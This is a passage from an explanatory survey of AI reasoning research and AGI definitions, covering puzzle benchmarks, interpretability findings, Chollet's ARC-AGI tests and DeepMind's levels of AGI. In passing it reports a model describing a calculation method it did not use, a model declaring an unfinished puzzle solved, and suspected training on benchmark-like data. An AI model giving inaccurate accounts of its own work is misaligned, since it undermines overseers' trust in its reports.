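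The models generated more intermediate reasoning as the puzzles grew, until the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed. Beyond that point they generated less, although most were well below their token limits. The effect was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues interpret it as a limit on how far such models can use additional reasoning.

Shojaee and colleagues also put a solution procedure into the prompt, and the models failed at about the same sizes as before. For the Tower of Hanoi, the procedure is to move all but the largest disk to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the rest on top of it, treating each smaller stack the same way. Critics pointed out that models probably know this procedure already and would gain nothing from being told it. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the less familiar Checker Jumping gave the same result. But the procedure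 they supplied for Checker Jumping is to try every possible move and go back after a dead end. Following it still requires a search, so this result is weak support for their claim that models can't carry out a method they have been given.

Oddly, the models could also make 31 correct moves in one puzzle but not 11 in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few of the larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web. If so, this result is their best evidence of recall, but the researchers could not count the examples because they had no access to the training data.

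### Long answers and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days in a comment that he says the AI model Claude Opus mostly wrote. He offers another explanation for the difference between puzzles, which is that each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, so a long solution can be easier than a short one that takes planning.

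His most damaging point was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Apple's team had used a three-person boat with six or more pairs, which is too many to cross. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the general condition: with *k* seats and *N* pairs, the puzzle has a solution only if *k* is at least 4 or *N* is at most 2*k* − 1. Apple's scoring program had counted every answer to the unsolvable puzzles as a failure.

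Adding a fourth seat to the boat makes the puzzle almost trivial. Two pairs cross, one pair returns to fetch the next, and this repeats until everyone is across. Actors never leave their own agents, so the rule about rivals no longer matters, and even 100 pairs need only 197 crossings. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reasoning models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs once the researchers excluded unsolvable ones. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. Shojaee and colleagues have since limited this test to fewer than six pairs, but they say their finding stands because the models already failed with three.

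Size is also misleading in the Tower of Hanoi, because each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens. The last column below is illustrative and based on the assumption that a model makes random errors at a rate of one per 1,000 moves.

| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens for the answer | Chance of no slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
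| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |

With 13 disks, the answer no longer fits into 64,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues have dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks. The last column is a bigger problem for their interpretation, because success falls from 77 to 2 per cent between eight and twelve disks even though no single move gets harder. A small, constant error rate looks like a sudden loss of ability when success is plotted against the number of disks.

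Neither effect fully explains the results. Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine disks, well below the token limit. He thinks they cut their answers short, and he cites one that ended with "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This may account for some failures and for part of the drop in reasoning effort, but not for illegal moves near the beginning. With ten disks, the first wrong move typically came within the first 100 or so of the 1,023. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, that made an illegal move at move 23 of a seven-disk puzzle. Its output stated after move 63 that the puzzle was finished, although the shortest solution takes 127 moves.

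The models must make more slips per move as the puzzle grows. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50. If the models made one slip in 45 moves whatever the size of the puzzle, they would solve the five-disk version only half the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at it. Shojaee and colleagues add that R1 did no better when they switched off the randomness with which models normally choose each token. That rules out unlucky token choices, but the model's internal calculations may still go wrong.

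*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* asked for the solution in smaller stages, which reduces the problem of length, and models still failed at around eight disks. Later experiments better separate the possible causes. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) asked models for only the first part of a ten-disk solution, varied how many moves that part contained, and relabelled the disks at random so that a memorised answer would be useless. Accuracy again collapsed as the number of moves grew. The curve matched a formula in which small random errors accumulate, and the paper attributes the collapse to these errors rather than to a failure of reasoning. The match doesn't prove that explanation, but a bigger puzzle can't have caused the collapse because the number of disks never changed. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the best strategy and has them write down the position after every move, which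 shows whether they chose the wrong move or lost track of the disks.

To avoid the long answer, Lawsen had asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Nearly all of their programs were correct, although he ran only a few trials. The models may have recalled the program, however, because it is a standard exercise for beginners and is probably in the training data. Shojaee and colleagues do not allow programs for that reason. They compare the puzzles to a maths exam in which students must integrate by hand, since the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the students understand.

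*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) used a less familiar task, tracing the result of a circuit with many layers. On deep circuits, advanced models were right about 1 per cent of the time without tools. When they could write and run code, they solved 44 of 50. Newer models therefore still fail without tools, but largely because they can't reliably carry out many steps in text. A model that can write a correct program for the task has not merely memorised the answer, even if it can't execute a thousand steps of that program itself.

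### What researchers find inside the models

These experiments all infer how a model works from its mistakes. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), by Kenneth Li and colleagues, instead looked inside a small language model that became known as Othello-GPT. In the board game Othello, two players place discs and turn over each other's. The researchers trained the model on 20 million games, each written only as a list of squares such as "E3, D3, C4", without showing it a board or telling it the rules. The trained model almost always proposed a legal next move. It still did so when the researchers left out of the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, so it can't have been repeating games it had seen.

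Li and colleagues then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to predict the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. It was wrong for 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with 26.2 per cent when they used an untrained copy of the model. Because a probe can find information that the model never uses, they also edited the internal activity to represent a board with one disc flipped. The model's proposed moves changed to fit the altered board.

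Othello-GPT built a working model of the game from lists of moves, which disproves the broad claim that a system trained only to predict the next symbol can learn nothing but surface patterns. But it had millions of examples of a game with 64 squares and fixed rules, and its model of the board is of no use for chess or for anything else. A system can therefore have an internal model of one domain and still be very narrow.

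In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how features inside the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku activated one another. Each feature corresponds roughly to a concept. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active first and then led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model had combined two facts, but the tracing also found a more direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the answer involved both reasoning and recall.

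For 36 + 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the carrying method taught in schools, so its explanation is poor evidence of what it did. The path for last digits resembles a small memorised table, but the model also used it in other settings, such as working out the year of a journal volume. A similar mechanism could help to explain why a different model, tested by Wu and colleagues, failed at sums in base nine. Knowing that 7 + 2 ends in 9 helps with every such sum in base ten but gives the wrong digit in base nine. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

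A model can predict data accurately without having found the rule behind them. Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) by training a model on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, from the shapes of their paths, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. To find out whether the model had learned only to predict orbits, as Kepler did, or had also learned Newton's law, the researchers trained it further on a small number of examples of the forces acting on planets. A model that had already learned the law should need few examples to predict the other forces correctly.

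The model predicted the forces poorly. The formula that Vafa and colleagues found to best describe its predictions bore little resemblance to Newton's and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. In a similar test, models trained on Othello often reconstructed a wrong board that allowed the same next moves as the right one. This is compatible with Li's result, because a probe detects what information is present in a model, while Vafa's test measures what the model relies on when it learns something new. The orbit model's failure shows why accuracy on one task is weak evidence of transfer. Newton's law also covers tides and falling apples, and a model that had learned only the shapes of orbits would have to learn each of these separately. A language model trained on physics textbooks might not fail in the same way, since the orbit model was trained only on orbits.

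## Chollet's learning-efficiency definition and the ARC-AGI tests

Vafa's orbit model predicted the planets' positions very accurately but learned little about the forces on them when given a few examples. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, had argued years earlier that this kind of learning matters more than accurate prediction. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Chollet also designed a set of puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1, to measure it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he later co-founded, has added two more tests, and the best AI models now do very well on all three.

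### How developers buy skill

Chollet criticizes ordinary benchmarks because developers can "buy" a high score, either by building in knowledge of the task, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, or by adding training data. He imagines a program that stores a vast number of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and handles a new situation by copying the move from the most similar stored one. With enough data it will play superbly, but it never gets better at situations unlike the stored ones. Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet objects to a machine that works from a lookup table, because its skill at one game doesn't show how well it would do at another.

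Chollet's real-world example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play in the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, it took only days for players who were not champions to find reliable ways to beat it. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, while a strong human player can do well with a new character on the first try.

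Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must be good at learning, and will probably learn other things well too. A chess program may play well because its engineers did the learning. Chollet concludes that no single task can demonstrate a machine's intelligence unless that task is learning a broad range of new tasks.

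### The definition

In simplified form, Chollet's measure is:

Intelligence = the average, over a chosen range of tasks, of value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

- Value is how much the tester cares about the task, and skill is the level the system reaches.
- Priors are the relevant knowledge the system has before it starts learning, as a share of the information in a full solution. Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest program, as Legg and Hutter do.
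- Experience is the relevant information that the system takes in while learning, on the same scale. A slow learner who needs the same lesson ten times gets charged for it more than once.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that neither the system's starting knowledge nor the shortest rule for the practice examples supplies. It runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a card game with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. The first had priors of 0.1 and needed experience of 0.3, so it scores 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. The second had priors of 0.2 and needed experience of 0.6, so it scores 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. A third system that starts with the complete solution has nothing left to generalise, so its generalisation difficulty is 0 and it scores 0 however well it plays.

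Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A learner is told that −0.75 belongs to class A and 0.15 to class B. The shortest rule that fits puts negative numbers in A and positive numbers in B, but it fails on the next number, −0.1, which belongs to B. A longer program that stores both examples and copies the class of the nearer one would have been right. Chollet concludes that the simplest summary of past data may discard information needed for future cases, which goes against the preference for simplicity in Legg and Hutter's measure. The short rule would have been right if −0.1 had belonged to A, so the example shows that the simplest rule can fail but not how often it does.

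As with universal intelligence, nobody can calculate the measure exactly. Chollet presents it as a guide for research and does not claim it is the only valid definition. Unlike Legg and Hutter, he thinks tests should stick to tasks that matter to people. He argues that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, just as a very fit person can climb mountains and swim across lakes but could not survive on Venus. On this view, general intelligence is a matter of degree, and anyone who wants a threshold has to choose both a range of tasks and a required efficiency.

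*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but reasonably questions whether the everyday idea of intelligence comes down to that alone. A machine that needed a million times more reading than a medical student could still be an excellent doctor. Its patients would have little reason to care how much it had read, unless a new disease appeared and the machine had to learn to treat it.

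### One puzzle, step by step

ARC-AGI-1 began as 1,000 puzzles: 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 that Chollet kept private. Each puzzle shows an average of 3.3 pairs of coloured grids, with up to 30 rows and 30 columns per grid. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one puzzle, the rule is that a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch.

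| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | `R . . . B` | `. . . R B` |
| Second demonstration | `B . . R .` | `B R . . .` |
| Test | `. . R . . . . B` | ? |

1. In the first demonstration, red moves three cells to the right and blue stays put. The rule could be "move red three cells right" or "move red until it touches blue".
2. In the second demonstration, red moves two cells to the left. That rules out the first idea and fits the second.
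3. In the test, red therefore moves right until it is next to blue, which gives `. . . . . . R B`.
4. The test-taker builds this grid from nothing, including its height and width. One wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Chollet allowed three tries, with no feedback except "correct" or "incorrect".

Each puzzle has its own rule, so stored answers don't help, and two or three examples are too few to fit a curve. The rules rely on what developmental psychologists call core knowledge: knowing that objects hold together and persist, recognizing that some things pursue goals, and understanding small numbers and basic geometry. Chollet left out words, arrows and anything else people learn at school. At least one of three people with high IQs had solved each puzzle.

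Chollet acknowledged that nobody had shown that success on ARC's puzzles predicted success at anything else, and that the 1,000 puzzles might overlap enough to allow shortcuts. He speculated that a machine at human level on ARC could learn a wide range of practical jobs from a handful of demonstrations, but added that this might be completely wrong.

### Two tests fall

In the first public competition, in 2020, the winning program solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. The best entry in 2024 reached 53.5 per cent with test-time training, in which a neural network adjusts to each puzzle before answering it. In December 2024, ARC Prize announced that a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with roughly 170 times as much computing. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) attributes the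 jump to reasoning during the test. Language models that answer directly still do poorly on these puzzles, however much text they were trained on.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format, but a puzzle may combine several rules or require the solver to apply one rule to the result of another. People spend about 300 seconds on each puzzle, compared with 30 in the first version. The best AI score rose from about 3 per cent in May 2025 to above 90 per cent in July 2026.

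Chollet had advised against tasks for which developers can generate new examples at will, but they can now do this for ARC. *ARC-GEN* (2025) describes a program that generates puzzles in the style of ARC. A company can also have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. ARC Prize believes something like this has happened, intentionally or not. Its evidence includes a fragment of reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched the numbers 3 and 6 with green and magenta. ARC uses the same colour code, but the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the test.

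The fragment is good evidence that Gemini had seen ARC puzzles in training. It is weaker evidence about the score, because knowing that 3 means green is not enough to solve a private puzzle. *PotARCin* (2026) proposes a more direct test of whether a model that has solved a puzzle can apply the same rule to closely related ones. Someone who has understood "move red until it touches blue" should be able to do this easily.

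A bigger difficulty is that the headline scores leave out most of the denominator in Chollet's formula. They count the puzzles a model solves but not its priors, which take the form of trillions of words and perhaps millions of practice puzzles. His 2019 paper recommended against using such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes, which would seem to exclude every large language model.

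Some much lower scores may therefore be more impressive by Chollet's definition. Mithil Vakde trained a small network from scratch on nothing but ARC puzzles, and argues in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that the test remains unsolved for anyone who cares about learning from little data. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, report a score of 13.33 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with a program that has no neural network and costs a small fraction of a cent per puzzle. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), systems of similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* shows part of this difference by plotting scores against the cost per puzzle, but that cost excludes training.

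### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report on the previous year, calls this the first major change of format since 2019. Chollet had suggested something similar in his original paper, because people usually solve problems by trying things out, which a fixed set of examples doesn't allow.

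A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The player has to explore, form an idea of how the game works, guess its goal and plan how to reach it. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The grid changes only when the player acts, so speed doesn't matter.

There are 25 public games and 110 private ones, and ARC Prize uses 55 of the private games to test commercial models. The designers tried to make practice on the public games less useful than before by giving the private ones different mechanics. They also compared games in pairs and regarded two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs. Outside researchers can't easily check the results because they have access only to the public games.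 *Schema* (2026) used the public games for that reason, but ARC Prize does not accept them as a measure of progress.

ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed it. The foundation dropped games that failed this condition. A typical person would not necessarily complete them all.

### The scoring rule

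The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number a person needed. For each level, the human baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it on their first attempt. A system's score for the level is (human actions ÷ system's actions)². Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. The table shows this calculation for an invented game of five levels, in which the system gets stuck on the last.

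| Level | Human actions | System's actions | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 3 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 4.42 and the weights to 15, so the system gets 4.42/15, or 29.5 per cent, for a game in which it completed four of five levels. The final score is the average over all games. The full rule gives a little extra credit for beating the human baseline, but no game can score more than the weighted share of levels completed.

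Squaring heavily penalises blind search. A system that takes ten times as many actions as a person scores 1 per cent for the level. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that restarting a level also counts as an action. Reasoning does not count, however, so a model may write a hundred pages before it acts without lowering its score. The rule measures experience within the game, which is one term of Chollet's formula, but again leaves out whatever the model learned beforehand.

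### From 0.5 to 62.7 per cent, or 99.9

At release, the highest score among the leading models was 0.50 per cent, by Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40 per cent, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 scored 0.20, and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.10.

Even then, the result depended heavily on the harness, the software around the model. ARC Prize had hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, and then tested the harnesses on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent in a variant of one game but stayed at 0 in another game. ARC Prize concluded that such gains don't carry over to unfamiliar games, and decided to use no harness on its official leaderboard. Its own example only partly supports that conclusion, because the game with the 97.1 per cent score was not one of the three that the researchers had worked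 on. Opus 4.6 could evidently play that new game with suitable help.

By the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize was reporting results for two harnesses. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on the 55 semi-private games for each setting of reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
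|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two harnesses differ in what information the model retains between requests. With the Standard harness, it keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning and to condense the conversation when it gets long.

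Memory seems to matter much more here than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that, with reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than its best result on the Standard harness. The adapter also made the runs cheaper, probably because the model did not have to repeat earlier work.

The right figure depends on the comparison. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for ranking models because it treats every company's model alike, and it believes that a future AGI should be able to cope under those conditions. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW, which had made the same mistake, notes that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8 per cent for Sol to 62.7 per cent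 for Astra, which is still a very large increase.

The Provider Adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people. The human testers had no notepad, but they could remember their earlier moves. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that the adapter is proprietary and closed to rival developers. That would be a good reason to keep it out of a ranking, but not to dismiss the score, because remembering a conversation is useful in any task, unlike a harness that contains hints about the games. ARC Prize also says that its open-source repository documents both set-ups.

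With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The designers had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines learned to finish the games. Astra's 99.9 per cent score cost 18,817 dollars, or about 340 dollars a game, while a human tester cost less than 20 dollars a game, including the bonus for completing it.

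### General intelligence, a narrow test or practice

There is a good case that Astra can learn. The games were private, random play almost never solves them, and a stored answer would be useless in a game with new rules. ARC Prize also examined Astra's notes and found that it had invented a compact shorthand for each game, recording where objects were, what each control did and which steps to take next. One would hope to see such notes from a system that was working out the rules.

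In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the system impressive and welcomes the notes as a vindication of his long-standing argument that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. But he thinks the key question is how robust this ability is, and nobody yet knows the answer. He expects the system to do best where a computer can check the answer, and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

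In the games, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, each level has a definite goal, and the whole world fits on a small grid. Very few jobs are like that. Chollet's worry that nobody had shown what scores on the test predict also applies to the games. People who score well on intelligence tests tend to do well at many other mental tasks, but this may not hold for machines, which may combine abilities differently.

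Training aimed at the test is harder to assess. ARC Prize published three sample games in July 2025, and it warns in its own paper that a developer could train a model on large numbers of similar games. It does not report whether Astra was trained this way. If it was, the model is still unlikely to have simply recalled solutions, because the private games differ from the public ones. It might have learned how to explore small grid games in general, a real skill but a much narrower one than the ability to learn anything a person can learn.

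The history of the series gives some reason for caution about high scores. Leading models did well on ARC-AGI-1 and then got about 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 later rose too, but those on ARC-AGI-3 started at 0.5 per cent. Ordinary people could still solve the tasks after each change, so the earlier scores had overstated how far the models' abilities would transfer. However, part of the last drop may have come from the lack of memory between moves, since Opus 4.6 scored higher with a harness.

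The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra quotes the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying that the model had effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark". But the foundation says of the model that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and recalls warning at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. It treats failure at games ordinary people can learn as proof that a system is not yet general, but a system that succeeds at them may still fail elsewhere.

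Chollet's most quoted opinion is out of date. He said on a podcast in 2024, before the first reasoning models appeared, that OpenAI had delayed AGI by five to ten years by drawing money and attention to language models, which he considered a dead end. Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* repeated the remark in October 2026. The 2026 paper on ARC-AGI-3, which lists Chollet as benchmark designer, credits reasoning models with some fluid intelligence, the ability to handle new problems. It still places them short of AGI because they reason well only in fields that their training covered and where a computer can verify the answers. By contrast, it describes people's reasoning as independent of what they know. That is too generous, since people also judge arguments better when the conclusion is believable. Chollet reviewed ARC Prize's post on Astra before publication,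 so its verdict is probably close to his present view.

When o3's results came out in December 2024, Chollet suggested that, in practice, AGI will have arrived when nobody can think of tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. For its next tests, ARC Prize is considering open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Case and Danger already refer to an ARC-AGI-4 devoted to open-ended innovation. Most people would find innovation or self-improvement of this kind hard. If ARC Prize chooses them because it has run out of easy tasks that AI fails, the point Chollet described will be much closer than ARC Prize's statement on Astra suggests.

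## Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

Before the ARC Prize Foundation defined AGI by a single threshold, researchers at Google DeepMind had proposed a scale with several levels. In *Position* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and six colleagues, including Legg, rate a system by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. They based the scale on the standard levels of automation for self-driving cars, which let engineers and regulators discuss the stages between an ordinary car and one that needs no driver.

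### Nine definitions and six principles

Morris and colleagues began by reviewing nine accounts of AGI or something close to it.

| Account | Standard | Their comment |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing's imitation game | A machine's text passes for a person's | It often shows how easy people are to fool |
| Philosopher John Searle's "strong AI" | The machine has a mind | Scientists have no agreed test for consciousness |
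| Gubrud | AI rivals the brain in complexity and speed, and can replace it in industry and war | Successful models don't need to learn as people do |
| Legg and Goertzel | A machine does the cognitive tasks people typically do | Which tasks, and which people? |
| AI researcher Murray Shanahan | A machine can learn as broad a range of tasks as a person | It rightly includes learning |
| OpenAI's charter | AI outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Some abilities have no clear price |
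| Marcus | AI is as flexible, resourceful and reliable as people, with five test tasks that include cooking in any kitchen | Passing five tasks may not be enough |
| DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman | AI turns 100,000 dollars into a million within months | It is narrow, and aiming only at profit could be risky |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | The language models of 2023 are already general enough | Generality is not enough if the answers are unreliable |

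They concluded that a good definition of AGI should follow six principles:

1. It judges what a system can do, whatever the process inside. A machine therefore needs neither consciousness nor human-like understanding.
2. It covers both generality and performance.
3. It requires cognitive tasks but not physical ones. The cognitive tasks include metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.
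4. It asks what a system could do, even if nobody has put the system to work.
5. It uses test tasks that people value in real life, even if they are hard to score.
6. It describes stages on the way to AGI as well as the destination.

The fourth principle ignores deployment, which rules out definitions based on profit or on jobs already replaced. According to ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024), Legg said that AI models might soon reach AGI but that practical deployment was "decades away", since costs had to fall and robotics had to mature. Under this principle, such a model would count as AGI before it was deployed.

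### The grid

The grid has six levels of performance and two kinds of scope. The examples are from Morris and colleagues, and the empty cells in the last column reflect their assessment in 2024.

| Level | Required performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small online jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Llama 2, Gemini |
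| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet (artificial superintelligence) |

From Level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer to adults who already have the skill. A system's English writing, for example, is compared only with that of literate, fluent adults.

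AlphaFold only predicts the shapes of proteins, so it belongs in the narrow column. It is at Level 5 because it beats the world's top scientists at that task. ChatGPT belongs in the general column because it handles a wide range of tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged it Competent at writing short essays and simple programs but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. A general system's rating is the minimum level it reaches on most tasks, so ChatGPT was rated Level 1, or "Emerging AGI".

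Rival definitions of AGI also correspond to different levels in the grid. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI had arrived corresponds to Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues match Legg's, Shanahan's and Suleyman's definitions to Competent AGI, and OpenAI's standard of replacing labour to Virtuoso AGI. People who disagree about whether a system is "AGI" may therefore agree on its level.

Some of the ratings are less strict than the percentiles imply. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. But the Expert level requires a comparison with skilled adults, so comparing DALL-E 2 with professional illustrators might give a lower rating.

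"Levels of AGI" adds that DALL-E 2 may be only Competent in practice, since most users struggle to write good prompts. This exposes a conflict between two of the paper's principles. A rating based on potential should assume an expert user, but one based on realistic tests should assume an ordinary user. The choice can greatly affect the result, just as GPT-6 Astra scored very differently on ARC-AGI-3 with two different harnesses.

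### Autonomy on a separate scale

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately, from 0 to 5. At level 0 a person works without AI. At level 1 the AI is a tool that handles small parts of a task, at level 2 it is a consultant that does substantial work when asked, and at level 3 it is an equal collaborator. At level 4 it leads the work while a person gives guidance, and at level 5 it is an agent that works alone.

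"Levels of AGI" keeps its scale of autonomy out of the definition of AGI because a system's abilities do not determine how people use it. Greater ability makes more autonomous uses possible, but designers and users still choose among them. Even if fully self-driving cars become common, examiners may want a car with no automation for driving tests. A hospital could use an AGI only to correct the grammar in its letters, and the system would still be an AGI. It might not qualify under OpenAI's charter, which limits AGI to "highly autonomous systems".

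The choice of autonomy level also affects risk. Morris and colleagues associate AI tools with the loss of human skills and the disruption of established industries, and they associate autonomous agents with the risks of misaligned goals and concentrated power. A regulator who knew only a model's AGI level would miss this difference. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) also treats autonomy as a design decision. It keeps the model's capability fixed and describes how an agent would handle one research request, about generative AI's effect on the American economy, at five levels of user involvement.

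This separation works well for limits on permission but less well for limits on ability. If a law firm insists on approving every letter written by Clerk, the hypothetical model from the first section, that requirement isn't evidence of how capable Clerk is. But Clerk also needs correction after about three hours, and a person who needed that much supervision would be less competent than one who didn't. The performance grid reflects this weakness only if its tasks include projects longer than three hours. METR measures the length of task a system can complete, an ability that doesn't depend on what the system's owner permits.

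### Which tasks make up "most"

A Competent AGI must match the median skilled adult on "most" cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks or set a percentage, and in ordinary English "most" can mean 51 per cent. They expect the required share to be very high, but probably below 100 per cent, because people's abilities are also uneven and people still count as generally intelligent.

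The difference matters when a system has a jagged profile, meaning it is very strong at some tasks and very weak at others. Suppose a system reaches the 95th percentile on six of ten tasks, the 60th on two, and the 20th on the last two, where it is still better than an unskilled person.

| Share of tasks required | Rating |
|---|---|
| More than half | Expert AGI |
| At least 80 per cent | Competent AGI |
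| At least 90 per cent | Emerging AGI |

The rating also depends on how testers divide up the tasks. Suppose another system passes four of ten tasks at the Competent level, and one of the four is programming. If the testers replace programming with eight separate programming languages and the system passes all of them, it passes 11 of 17 tasks, or 65 per cent, without any improvement. As Majumdar argued, a claim of generality needs a stated distribution of tasks.

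Some tasks may also be required. Morris and colleagues call metacognitive abilities prerequisites for generality, but later leave open whether a system must always have them. Clerk could count as a Competent AGI on desk work, since it does 90% of the tasks as well as the median professional. But it fails if a system must learn new skills efficiently, because it needs far more examples than a new employee.

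"Levels of AGI" proposes no benchmark, but it describes one that testers would keep extending with new tasks. According to the paper, testers can show that a system is not an AGI at a given level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's requirement that a system reach that level on "most" tasks, which allows some failures. It would fit much better with a requirement that the system handle nearly all tasks.

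A single label also hides which abilities are strong. Morris and colleagues warn that expert knowledge of chemical engineering could be dangerous in a system that is still poor at ethical reasoning, and they recommend that developers publish the full mixture of levels with each model. Without it, one model can receive several ratings. Their own grid lists leading language models as Level 1 general systems and also, for short essays and simple coding, as Level 2 narrow systems. ITPro Today reported Legg as saying in 2024 that current models were at Level 3 (Expert), though still narrow. These ratings refer to different sets of tasks, so they needn't contradict one another, but a headline that a model has "reached Level 3" would mislead most readers.

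### Between narrow and general

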